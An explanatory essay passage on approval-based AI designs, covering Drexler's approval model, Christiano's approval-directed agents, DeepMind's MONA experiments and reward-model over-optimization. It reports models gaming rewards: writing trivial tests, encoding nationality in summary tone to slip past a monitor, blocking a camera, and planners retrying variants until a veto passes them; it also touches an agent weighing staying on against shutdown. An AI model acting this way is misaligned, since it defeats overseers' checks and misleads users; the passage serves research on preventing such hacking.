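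An example from voting theory shows how this can happen. Suppose three critics compare the trips to Lisbon two at a time, and the majority decides. The first critic judges by price, the second by distance from the meeting, and the third by the convenience of the departure time.

| Critic | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £290 trip | £380 trip | £590 trip |
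| Distance from the meeting | £380 trip | £590 trip | £290 trip |
| Departure time | £590 trip | £290 trip | £380 trip |

The £290 trip beats the £380 trip by two votes to one, the £380 trip beats the £590 trip, and the £590 trip beats the £290 trip. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each critic's preferences are consistent. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would have to give each trip a higher number than the one it beats.

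Drexler adds that in game theory, rational agents can reach outcomes that are worse for all of them than some alternative. A commenter on McCluskey's review asked whether this would still be true of agents with a better decision theory, which might let them cooperate where ordinary agents fail. Drexler's approval model would not cooperate this way, because a fixed function cannot negotiate.

His more basic objection is that people can deal with the members of a group separately. A user can ask a planner for options and then ask a competing planner to criticize them. Treating the planner and the approval model as one agent assumes that the user can only communicate with the pair as a whole, which depends on the product. If a travel app shows a single "Book" button and hides the rejected trips and their scores, its user cannot query the planner and the approval model separately, although its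 engineers can.

These arguments show that a system of services *need not* act as a single agent, but they leave open whether a planner and an approval model would. The pair is much simpler than a group of competing critics, because the planner can take its whole ranking from the approval model, so their rankings don't conflict. Suppose the planner chooses the action with the highest average approval, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The objection is then right on this point, because the pair chooses exactly as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes, with predicted approval as the utility function.

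But describing the pair as a utility maximizer doesn't show whether it is dangerous. The same description fits a planner that uses approval as a veto, if we give every rejected trip an enormous negative utility, and a planner that ignores approval and books the cheapest trip. A travel service that maximizes something until it has booked a trip is very different from an agent that seeks control of the world.

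Drexler accepts that people could combine services to build a dangerous agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge by accident when services interact. He writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and recommends studying both how to design stable systems and how unintended agents might behave. He is particularly worried about systems built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

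McCluskey is more hopeful that machine-learning developers can agree on which systems have narrow goals, at least in most of the cases that matter. A program designed to maximize a company's share price clearly lacks a narrow goal, unlike one that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its previous state. Memory makes the cases in between harder to classify. A travel service that remembers a user's favourite seat still has a narrow goal, but one that learns over several years how to make the user travel more often may not.

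### Two choice rules for the trip to Lisbon

Whether the travel service counts as an agent matters less to its user than whose goal it pursues, and this depends on how the planner uses the approval score. Let *g*(*a*) measure how well trip *a* meets the goal that the user has stated. If the user wants the cheapest trip, *g*(*a*) is minus the price. Let *Q*(*a*) be the trip's predicted approval and *t* the lowest approval that the veto allows. With approval as a veto, the planner's rule is:

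maximize *g*(*a*) subject to *Q*(*a*) ≥ *t*.

With approval as the target, the rule is:

maximize *Q*(*a*).

The second rule does not include the user's goal, so if *Q* stays the same, the choice of trip also stays the same, whatever the user now wants.

This example illustrates the difference, using the earlier scores of 0.15 for the £290 trip, 0.70 for the £380 trip and 0.90 for the £590 trip, with a veto threshold of 0.3. The approval model stays fixed while the user changes the request. In the last row, the user no longer wants to travel, but the model, which learned from last year's trips, scores staying at home at only 0.20.

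| What the user wants | Best choice for that goal | Approval as veto | Approval as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest price | £290 trip | £380 trip | £590 trip |
| A hotel near the meeting | £380 trip | £380 trip | £590 trip |
| A late departure | £590 trip | £590 trip | £590 trip |
| To stay at home | No trip | £380 trip | £590 trip |

In the first three rows, where the approval model acts as a veto, the user still sets the goal. The user supplies the ranking and the model only removes trips from the list, so a new request can produce a new booking. When approval is the target, the approval model supplies the ranking both before and after the user changes their mind. The user who wants a late departure gets one, but only because the model's ranking happens to match the request.

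The last row shows a mistake in the design of the veto. Staying at home scores below 0.3, so the planner rejects it and books the cheapest trip that passes, even though the user has cancelled. Designers can prevent this by exempting the option of doing nothing from the veto and by letting a cancellation end the task before the planner compares any scores. Such a cancellation would also stop a service that uses approval as its target, because it doesn't depend on how the service chooses between options.

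The reverse test changes the approval model while the user's wishes stay the same. Suppose the user wants the lowest price and a new version of the model raises the score of the £380 trip from 0.70 to 0.95. The service with the target switches from the £590 trip to the £380 one, though the user's request has not changed. The service with the veto books the £380 trip as before. If the new version instead lowers that score to 0.25, the veto removes the £380 trip and the user pays £590. With the veto, a new version of the model therefore affects the booking only when it moves a score across the threshold, but then the change can be expensive.

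The third test is whether the user can overrule the prediction by choosing the £290 trip from the list. The veto blocks this unless the designers have included an override. A service with approval as its target could allow it too, by listing all the trips, highest scores first, and waiting for the user to choose. The model then only makes recommendations, and the user decides which trip the service books. Drexler recommends something close to this for important decisions.

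A defender of approval as the target could object that a good model would take the request *r* into account, giving a score *Q*(*a*, *r*). If the model has learned that people who ask for the lowest price dislike paying £590, it will lower that trip's score, and the booking will follow the user's change of mind without any retraining. But the model then treats the request as evidence of what the user will approve of, and other evidence can outweigh it. A user who has given river views five stars on every previous trip may ask for the lowest price and still get the river view. With the veto, past ratings can only remove trips from the list, and the request determines the choice among the rest.

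A planner can also mix the two rules by maximizing *g*(*a*) + *λQ*(*a*), where *λ* is the number of pounds it will spend to raise predicted approval from 0 to 1. With the same three trips and a user who wants the lowest price, the planner books the £290 trip if *λ* is below about £164, the £380 trip if *λ* is between £164 and £1,050, and the £590 trip if *λ* is higher. When *λ* is £2,000, the user's goal is still in the formula but no longer affects this booking. A user who sees only the booking would have trouble telling this service from one that uses approval as its target.

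### What the veto still imposes

Even a well-designed veto can cost the user money. In the example, the cheapest trip that passes costs £90 more than the one the user asked for. The extra cost rises with the threshold, and above 0.90 the service cannot book anything. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has some control over the user's choices, even though the user supplies the goal.

Some of that control is justified, as with the refusal to enter a false date of birth. But a veto on an uncomfortable night protects only the user, who may know better than the model. Designers could use two approval models instead. One would predict other people's objections, and the user could not override its veto. The other would predict the user's reaction and only issue a warning.

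Leaving the goal with the user also does not make the goal safe. In Dai's example, a person asks for a cure for cancer and the planner maximizes the number of cures, subject to a veto. The goal is external, since a person supplied it and can withdraw it, but it has no natural limit. The planner will search for the plan with the most cures among those that pass, including any that pass only because the approval model has misjudged them. For the trip to Lisbon, such a mistake might mean a bad night for the user. For a cancer plan, safety has to come mainly from Drexler's limits on tasks, resources and side effects, and the approval model can only supplement them.

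Ngo's overseer creates a further difficulty, because a service's client can be another program. Suppose the travel company adds a coordinator that divides each request among a flight service, a hotel service and a payment service. The company trains it to earn high ratings from customers, and it learns that customers give better ratings after staying in hotels with views. A user asks for the lowest price, but the coordinator sends the hotel service a request for the cheapest room with a river view. The hotel service has a bounded task and an external goal, and it changes its booking when its client changes the request. But its client is the coordinator, so a developer who tested the hotel service alone would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the developer would have to change the user's request and check whether the final booking changed with it.

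## The view that systems should act on predicted approval of each step

Paul Christiano's proposal fits the critics' description, since the system is an agent that maximizes predicted approval. He argues that it can still be safe if the approval is for its next action rather than for the state of the world that action is meant to bring about.

### The choice rule

Christiano described approval-directed agents in 2014, five years before Drexler's report. At each decision, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If *R*(*a*) is the rating the overseer would give action *a*, the rule is

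maximize E[*R*(*a*)],

where E is the average over the agent's uncertainty about the rating. The overseer supplies some real ratings and the agent predicts the rest.

Under this rule, results count only because the overseer thinks about them when rating an action. An agent that plays chess this way makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if a move that looks strange to the overseer would win. Christiano accepts that this limits the agent to its own ability or its overseer's, whichever is weaker, because an action has to look good to both.

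In return, he expects mistakes to do less harm. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes careless too. An agent with a mistaken goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who would correct it. In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an agent that has been told to shut down but calculates that it could serve its users better by staying on. The agent shuts down if the overseer would rate that more highly than staying on.

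Acting on the predicted approval of each step helps a system change its actions when the user changes their mind. If a meeting in Lisbon moves online, the service should predict that the user would now give booking a flight a low rating. But the predictor has to take the news into account, whether it scores actions or outcomes.

The overseer also has to rate actions in the right way. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. The overseer can prevent this by rating a fatal crossing far below zero. It could also rate actions using only what the agent could know, in which case the detour is better.

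### Approving a step and approving its outcome

Drexler's formula applies approval to a forecast outcome, but his report for the Future of Humanity Institute also describes models that predict approval of actions. A system can act differently depending on whether it uses approval of outcomes or of actions, even when the same person supplies both.

Suppose the travel service works in two steps. It first writes a checklist of what the user needs. Then it books a trip and sends the user a report on how well the trip meets the checklist. The scores here are invented:

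| Checklist | User's rating of the checklist | Best trip available | Predicted approval of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten needs, including a bed every night | 0.9 | Meets eight of the ten | 0.8 |
| Two needs that any trip would meet | 0.2 | Meets both | 1.0 |

A service that maximizes approval of the outcome writes the short checklist, because it predicts that a perfect report will please the user more. If the service instead maximizes approval of each step, it writes the long checklist, because a user who saw both would prefer the long one.

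The service could instead predict approval of the trip itself, which would solve the problem in this case. But people have to judge most outcomes from evidence, and a system that plans several steps ahead can often affect that evidence.

Christiano also thinks actions are easier to judge than outcomes. Judging a possible future might require people to evaluate billions of years of history and societies very unlike their own. To judge an action well enough to guide an AI system, the overseer needs only the information available to the system. *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of a system choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can judge the choice by working out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the system's evidence, without finding out which one does, as judging the outcome would require.

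People can make judgements of this second kind today with help from AI assistants, and developers can use those judgements as training data. Christiano considers it an open question whether perhaps a week of such help would inform people well enough.

### Drexler's approval model as a prior

Drexler suggests that a general approval model could help such agents by providing "strong priors". A prior is an estimate someone holds before seeing the evidence in a particular case. Here it would be a first guess at the overseer's rating, which the overseer's real ratings would then correct.

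Drexler does not give a formula, but a simple one from statistics is a weighted average. Let *m* be the general model's prediction, *x* the average of *n* ratings the overseer has given to similar actions, and *k* the number of ratings that the general model's prediction is worth. The combined prediction is

(*km* + *nx*) / (*k* + *n*).

Suppose the travel service is considering a room shared with a colleague, and the general model predicts a rating of 0.2 because most people dislike sharing. This user doesn't mind and has rated one shared room 0.9. If *k* is 4, the combined prediction is 0.34. After sixteen such ratings it is 0.76, which mostly reflects the user's own taste. If *k* is 100, the prediction after sixteen ratings is still only 0.30. A strong prior helps most when the user has given few ratings, but it can continue to outweigh the ratings of a user with unusual tastes.

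### Turning the idea into a training method

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed and tested a version of this idea in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Rohin Shah, who had summarized Drexler's report, was the senior author.

The method changes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. If *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ the reward for the next and so on, the system learns to maximize the expected value of

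*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …,

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA drops all the later rewards and maximizes

*r*₁ + *b*₁,

where *b*₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the current step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system therefore gets its foresight from the overseer's judgement. The overseer must not base that judgement on what actually happened after the step.

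MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward over several steps in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. For example, writing a short checklist in order to get a perfect report takes two steps, neither of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current ones. A MONA agent still has a reason to mislead whoever rates the current step.

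MONA also differs from Christiano's agent, which predicts a rating each time it acts. MONA uses ratings during training, and the finished system then acts on what it has learned. A user who changes their mind after training has to rely on how the system responds to new instructions.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether a step also got credit for later rewards.

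The first environment resembles the checklist example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests on correctness but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

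With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed every test but did not sort. The model trained with MONA earned less reward from its own tests but did better on the researchers' separate tests. The researchers trained each version ten times.

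The overseer in this experiment did not consider test coverage, and would have given full marks to ten correct but trivial tests. MONA worked here because it removed the reward for making the second step easier, so training did not push the model away from the varied tests it already wrote. A model that started out writing less varied tests might not have done so well.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

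0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored much higher, though the monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. This model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. Changing only the stated nationality sharply lowered its score but barely affected the MONA model's.

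The monitor had little effect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it in the tone of the summary. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a grid of sixteen squares. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects the box going in. But the agent earns a point for each box, so it can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The approval scores came from a program that played as intended. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary reinforcement learning, but learned to push in just one box under MONA. MONA also succeeded when the agent started out blocking the camera.

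These environments show how MONA works more than how often it would be needed, because the researchers designed them to reward hacking. The researchers also tried a series of auctions in which two agents could gain by taking turns winning at low prices. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

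### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score. Hacking returned, with the model learning to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to the profitable decision. Although the model had no incentive to cooperate with its own later steps, it could still raise its approval score by influencing the copy.

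Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. The safest is for overseers to ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, though this rules out any plan they could not carry out. Overseers can also judge whether a step would be useful to the agent, which allows more plans, or leave the judgement to a better predictor. Simulating the results brings back more of the original problem, and waiting for the real results recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

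Using Drexler's approval model would leave the judgement to a predictor. The researchers warn about this with the example of a prediction market. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary would bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. An approval model trained to predict how satisfied people will eventually be could make the same mistake.

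Developers could instead train the approval-predicting model on what people think of a step before they see its results. The written record is a less convenient source for this, because the judgments in news reports and court records were mostly made after people knew how the actions turned out.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in the grid game. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether the agent was playing as intended and the other to predict whether it was hacking. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. The table compares Heath's best run with results that the original researchers had released for agents controlled by small neural networks:

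| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and it usually failed to do anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might teach it to play properly or to block the camera. Most of Heath's settings also had only one run, so chance could have affected the results.

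### When the overseer does not understand the step

Approval of a step is worth little if the overseer cannot tell what the step does. Yudkowsky's DNA sequence example applies here too, because sending the sequence to a laboratory is a single step that the overseer can only approve on trust or refuse.

Christiano's answer is to improve the overseer along with the agent. People would start by supervising a weak system, then use it to help them supervise a slightly stronger one, and so on. At each stage, the overseer and its assistants together need to understand only a little more than the agent they are rating. But if one stage fails, the overseer may approve a bad assistant for the next stage.

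Designers can also make the steps smaller. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can still evaluate accurately. They would also let the agent explain a step before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this makes it easier for the agent to win approval for a bad step. MONA does not protect against hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, a program could list the expected answer to each test, so the researchers penalized long programs to discourage this.

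A similar worry is that, to predict ratings well, an agent might use an internal process that pursues its own goals. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that building a system that reliably maximizes approval could be nearly as hard as controlling AI in general. Christiano replies that internal errors would rarely cause disasters, because the final action still needs a high rating. This safeguard works only if the overseer would recognize a dangerous action.

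### When harmless steps add up

A travel service might ask to read the user's calendar, then their email, and later to store a bank card and make small payments without confirmation. A user could reasonably approve each request and end up with a service that can spend their money all year. Small risks also add up. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious mistake that the overseer misses, there is about a 63 percent chance of at least one such mistake over a hundred steps.

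Overseers can reduce this danger by rating each step in light of the earlier ones, so that a user who remembers granting access to the email gives the request to make payments a lower score. MONA also stops rewarding an agent in training for what its current step makes possible later, so the agent has no incentive to ask for the card today in order to make payments next month.

But removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent can take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well. In 2020, Richard Ngo raised the possibility that training could also produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, even though it rewards only the next step.

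Ngo also argued that approval of actions may not be so different from approval of outcomes. If a supervisor approves whatever seems likely to lead to more berries, the agent learns to do whatever the supervisor expects will produce berries, which could include gaining resources and power. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world for berries. They disagreed mainly about whether people can judge actions other than by predicting their results. If people can't, the protection comes from the supervisor's chance to reject unacceptable methods at each step, and a sequence of methods that all look acceptable would get through.

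### When nobody can see that a plan is good

Approving one step at a time also rules out good plans that people do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move a low rating, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning to play it.

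In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. For most tasks, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the scoring, and the score alone can't show which. In the loan experiment, for example, training with MONA yielded less than half of the highest possible reward, but all of the missing reward would have come from using nationality.

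MONA agents can still do better than their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval for each possible step accurately reflects how well an expert would do after it, an agent that always takes the step with the highest approval will get at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can compare every option at each step, including some the expert may overlook. A travel service could check 6,000 combinations of flights and hotels to find ones that its user would recognize as good but would never have time to find.

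Designers can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead and rely on the overseer's judgement beyond that. In Camera Dropbox, agents that planned further ahead generally completed the task more often, but beyond a certain point they began to block the camera. With less accurate approval scores, they had to plan further ahead to play well. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, the agents could safely plan further ahead. In a real task, designers would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess how far ahead to let the agent plan. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, because people could still detect and correct most of those systems' hacks, and the loss of performance was not yet worth it.

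## What happens when a system searches for what the approval model scores highly

MONA limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan. But a system can still search hard within a single step, by comparing thousands of plans and taking the one with the highest predicted approval. As it compares more plans, the approval model's errors tend to account for more of the winning plan's score. This happens even if the approval model never changes, its errors average zero and the planner only looks for the best plan.

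### Why the winning plan tends to disappoint

A plan can score highly because people would approve of it or because the model overestimates how much they would. The top-scoring plan usually benefits from both, so its score tends to be too high even if the model's errors average out across all the plans.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2011) gives the size of the effect when all the options are equally good. On average, the chosen option's estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options, and by about two with thirty.

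The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. If their values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 98 percent of the time and overestimates by only 0.07. When a travel planner has 6,000 combinations of flights and hotels, many are about equally good, so the curse is likely to be strong.

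### A search through a thousand plans

Suppose a planner generates 1,000 plans at random. People's true approval of these plans follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The approval model's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of true approval. Each plan's score is its true approval plus the model's error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

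The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. If *V* is the variance of true approval and *W* the variance of the errors, a plan with score *p* has an expected true approval of

*p* × *V* / (*V* + *W*).

Here *V* and *W* are both 1, so the winner is truly worth only about 2.3. The other half of its score is error.

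The search still helped, since a plan chosen at random would be worth 0 on average. A perfect model would have found one worth 3.24. The danger is in treating the score as the plan's actual value. A company might let the system carry out any plan that scores at least 4 without asking a person, but a plan that scores exactly 4 has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being worth that much.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand about such options. In this example, the correction halves every score, which removes the forecast's upward bias but leaves the same plan in first place. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. For instance, a familiar plan might score 2 with an error variance of 0.25, while a strange one scores 3 with an error variance of 4. The correction reduces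 the familiar plan's score to 1.6 and the strange plan's to 0.6, so the familiar plan ranks first.

### When a few mistakes are very large

When the approval model's errors are normally distributed, more searching always finds a better plan on average, although the gap between the model's score and people's actual rating keeps growing. A small change to the example reverses this. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a flaw that the model mistakes for a great advantage, so that it scores the plan at 10 when people would rate it −3. The planner chooses a flawed plan whenever it finds one.

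| Plans examined | True approval of the winner, normal errors only | True approval of the winner, with rare flawed plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −3.00 |

True approval now rises until around sixty plans, then falls. Beyond about 550 plans, the planner would do better to pick one at random. This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

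*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the result depends on the chance of extreme errors. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, it shrinks at least as fast as an exponential curve.

One of their theorems concerns a system that picks at random among options whose scores exceed a threshold. It assumes that the errors are independent of true value and that their tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen option falls back to the average of all the options, because a very high score most likely combines an enormous error with an ordinary true value. If the errors are independent but their tail is light enough,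 and true value has no upper bound, the average true value of the chosen option instead rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are approval models trained on human ratings and used to steer language models. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 passages written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found no scores extreme enough to cause the problem. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, though the researchers could try only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

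Light tails are not enough if errors depend on how good a plan is. In another example from the same work, a model scores very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes large errors, averaging zero, on middling plans, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. As a planner requires higher scores, the plans that qualify are increasingly middling ones that the model has overrated, so the planner ends up with a plan worth no more than 1.

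### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a predictor by its average error on a sample of cases, which can hide rare mistakes that a search will find. Suppose approval runs from 0 to 1 and the model is right about every plan except one in 10,000, which it scores at 1 although people would rate it 0. Its average squared error is only 0.0001. But a planner that examines 10,000 random plans has a 63 percent chance of finding such a plan, and will then rank it above every plan that people would rate below 1.

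Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this. They studied best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers to a request and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Let *ε*² be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's answers. Let *C* measure how rarely the language model produces answers as good as those of some better system. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall compared with that better system is at most about

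*C* / *N* + √(*N* × *ε*²).

As *N* grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the shortfall grows at the same rate as the second term. On a scale from 0 to 1 with *ε* = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for 100 answers and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000.

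The formula gives the worst case. Errors spread evenly over all answers would do less damage than the same average error concentrated in a few. But developers who know only the average can't tell how the errors are distributed.

### The over-optimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the rise and fall of true approval using language models from the GPT-3 series. The experiment needed an enormous number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons to predict its judgements.

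The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against each small model and scored the results with the gold model. They optimized the answers through best-of-*n* sampling and through reinforcement learning, which changed the language model itself to earn higher scores. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

To compare different amounts of optimization, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from its starting point. Their measure, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. These formulas fitted the gold score:

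| Method | Gold score | Distance at which it peaks | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *d*(*α* − *βd*) | *α* / 2*β* | *α* / *β* |
| Reinforcement learning | *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) | e^(*α*/*β* − 1) | e^(*α*/*β*) |

The constants *α* and *β* differ between methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Roughly, *α* measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and *β* measures how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The last two columns follow from the formulas by calculus. For best-of-*n*, the score peaks halfway to the point where the entire gain is lost, and for reinforcement learning it peaks a little over a third of the way there.

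Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. The formula also implies that best-of-*n* does damage slowly. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, a system would have to examine roughly fifty billion to lose the whole gain, assuming the formula held that far. Reinforcement learning can move as far from the original model more easily, because each round of training starts from where the last one ended.

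Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. More training data generally helped too, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not make over-optimization noticeably worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping. One possible remedy is to retrain the reward model on the answers that optimization now produces. By their formula, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with fresh ratings before each, would add *βd* log *k* to the final gold score, though they did not test this.

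The gold model stood in for human raters, so these curves leave out any gap between what raters mark as better and what they want. The systems were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

### More human judgements help slowly

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) applied this design to models closer to current ones to study how much more human feedback would help. They trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then tested each smaller model on 128 new requests, with 8,192 answers to each request, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*N* reached at any sample size.

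The peak gain rose linearly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Increasing *M* 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log *M*) by only 40 percent. For the smallest model, log *M* fitted almost as well, but the data clearly ruled out a gain proportional to *M* or √*M*.

Aouad and colleagues also proved limits on the gain in a simplified setting where the true values of answers are normally distributed. The gain depends on the smaller of two quantities: how far the system's answers have moved from their starting point and the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the request. They recommend increasing the two together, so a planner with few human judgements about a kind of plan should not search very hard among plans of that kind.

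### Consulting a model that never changes

Drexler's case for a separate approval model relies partly on keeping it fixed while other services use it. Best-of-*N* meets this condition. The reward model and the language model both stay fixed, and neither is rewarded for high scores. The system samples *N* answers and keeps the one that scores highest. True quality can still fall as it samples more, because the search itself selects for high scores.

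Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define this kind of failure as true quality falling while the predicted score keeps rising. They prove that for best-of-*n* and several related methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as the system searches harder. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

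They also trained small reward models on judgements from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each small model then chose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests. In some runs, true quality peaked and then fell. In others, the reward model was so poor that picking an answer at random worked best.

The same problem appears in tasks with definite right answers, where no gold model is needed. Huang and colleagues had Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini answer questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used reward models to choose among 8,192 answers to each. Compared with taking Phi-3-Mini's first answer, accuracy was 5.6 percent lower with the weakest of four reward models and 13.1 percent higher with the strongest. So a frozen predictor can be safe to search against, but freezing alone doesn't ensure this, because it also depends on how good the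 predictor is and how hard the system searches.

### How a veto turns into a target

A veto seems to avoid these problems because the planner ranks plans by the user's goal and uses the approval model only to reject some of them. For plans that arrive once each, a veto works well. Suppose 1 percent of plans are objectionable, and the model misses 10 percent of these while wrongly rejecting 2 percent of acceptable plans. Out of 10,000 plans, the results are:

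| Kind of plan | Submitted | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Objectionable | 100 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9,900 | 9,702 |

The share of objectionable plans falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

But a planner may respond to a rejection by revising the plan and submitting it again. If each variant of an objectionable plan has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *k* variants passes is

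1 − 0.9^*k*.

If each variant of a plan independently has a 10 percent chance of scoring above the model's threshold, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent for three variants, 88 percent for 20 and 99 percent for 44. A planner that keeps trying variants is searching for a plan that scores above the threshold, as it would if approval were its target. The only difference is that it stops at the first success.

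A more accurate model helps, but it has to be very accurate. If it misses only 1 percent of objectionable plans, at least one of 20 variants still gets through 18 percent of the time. Reducing that to 1 percent requires a model that misses only about one objectionable plan in 2,000.

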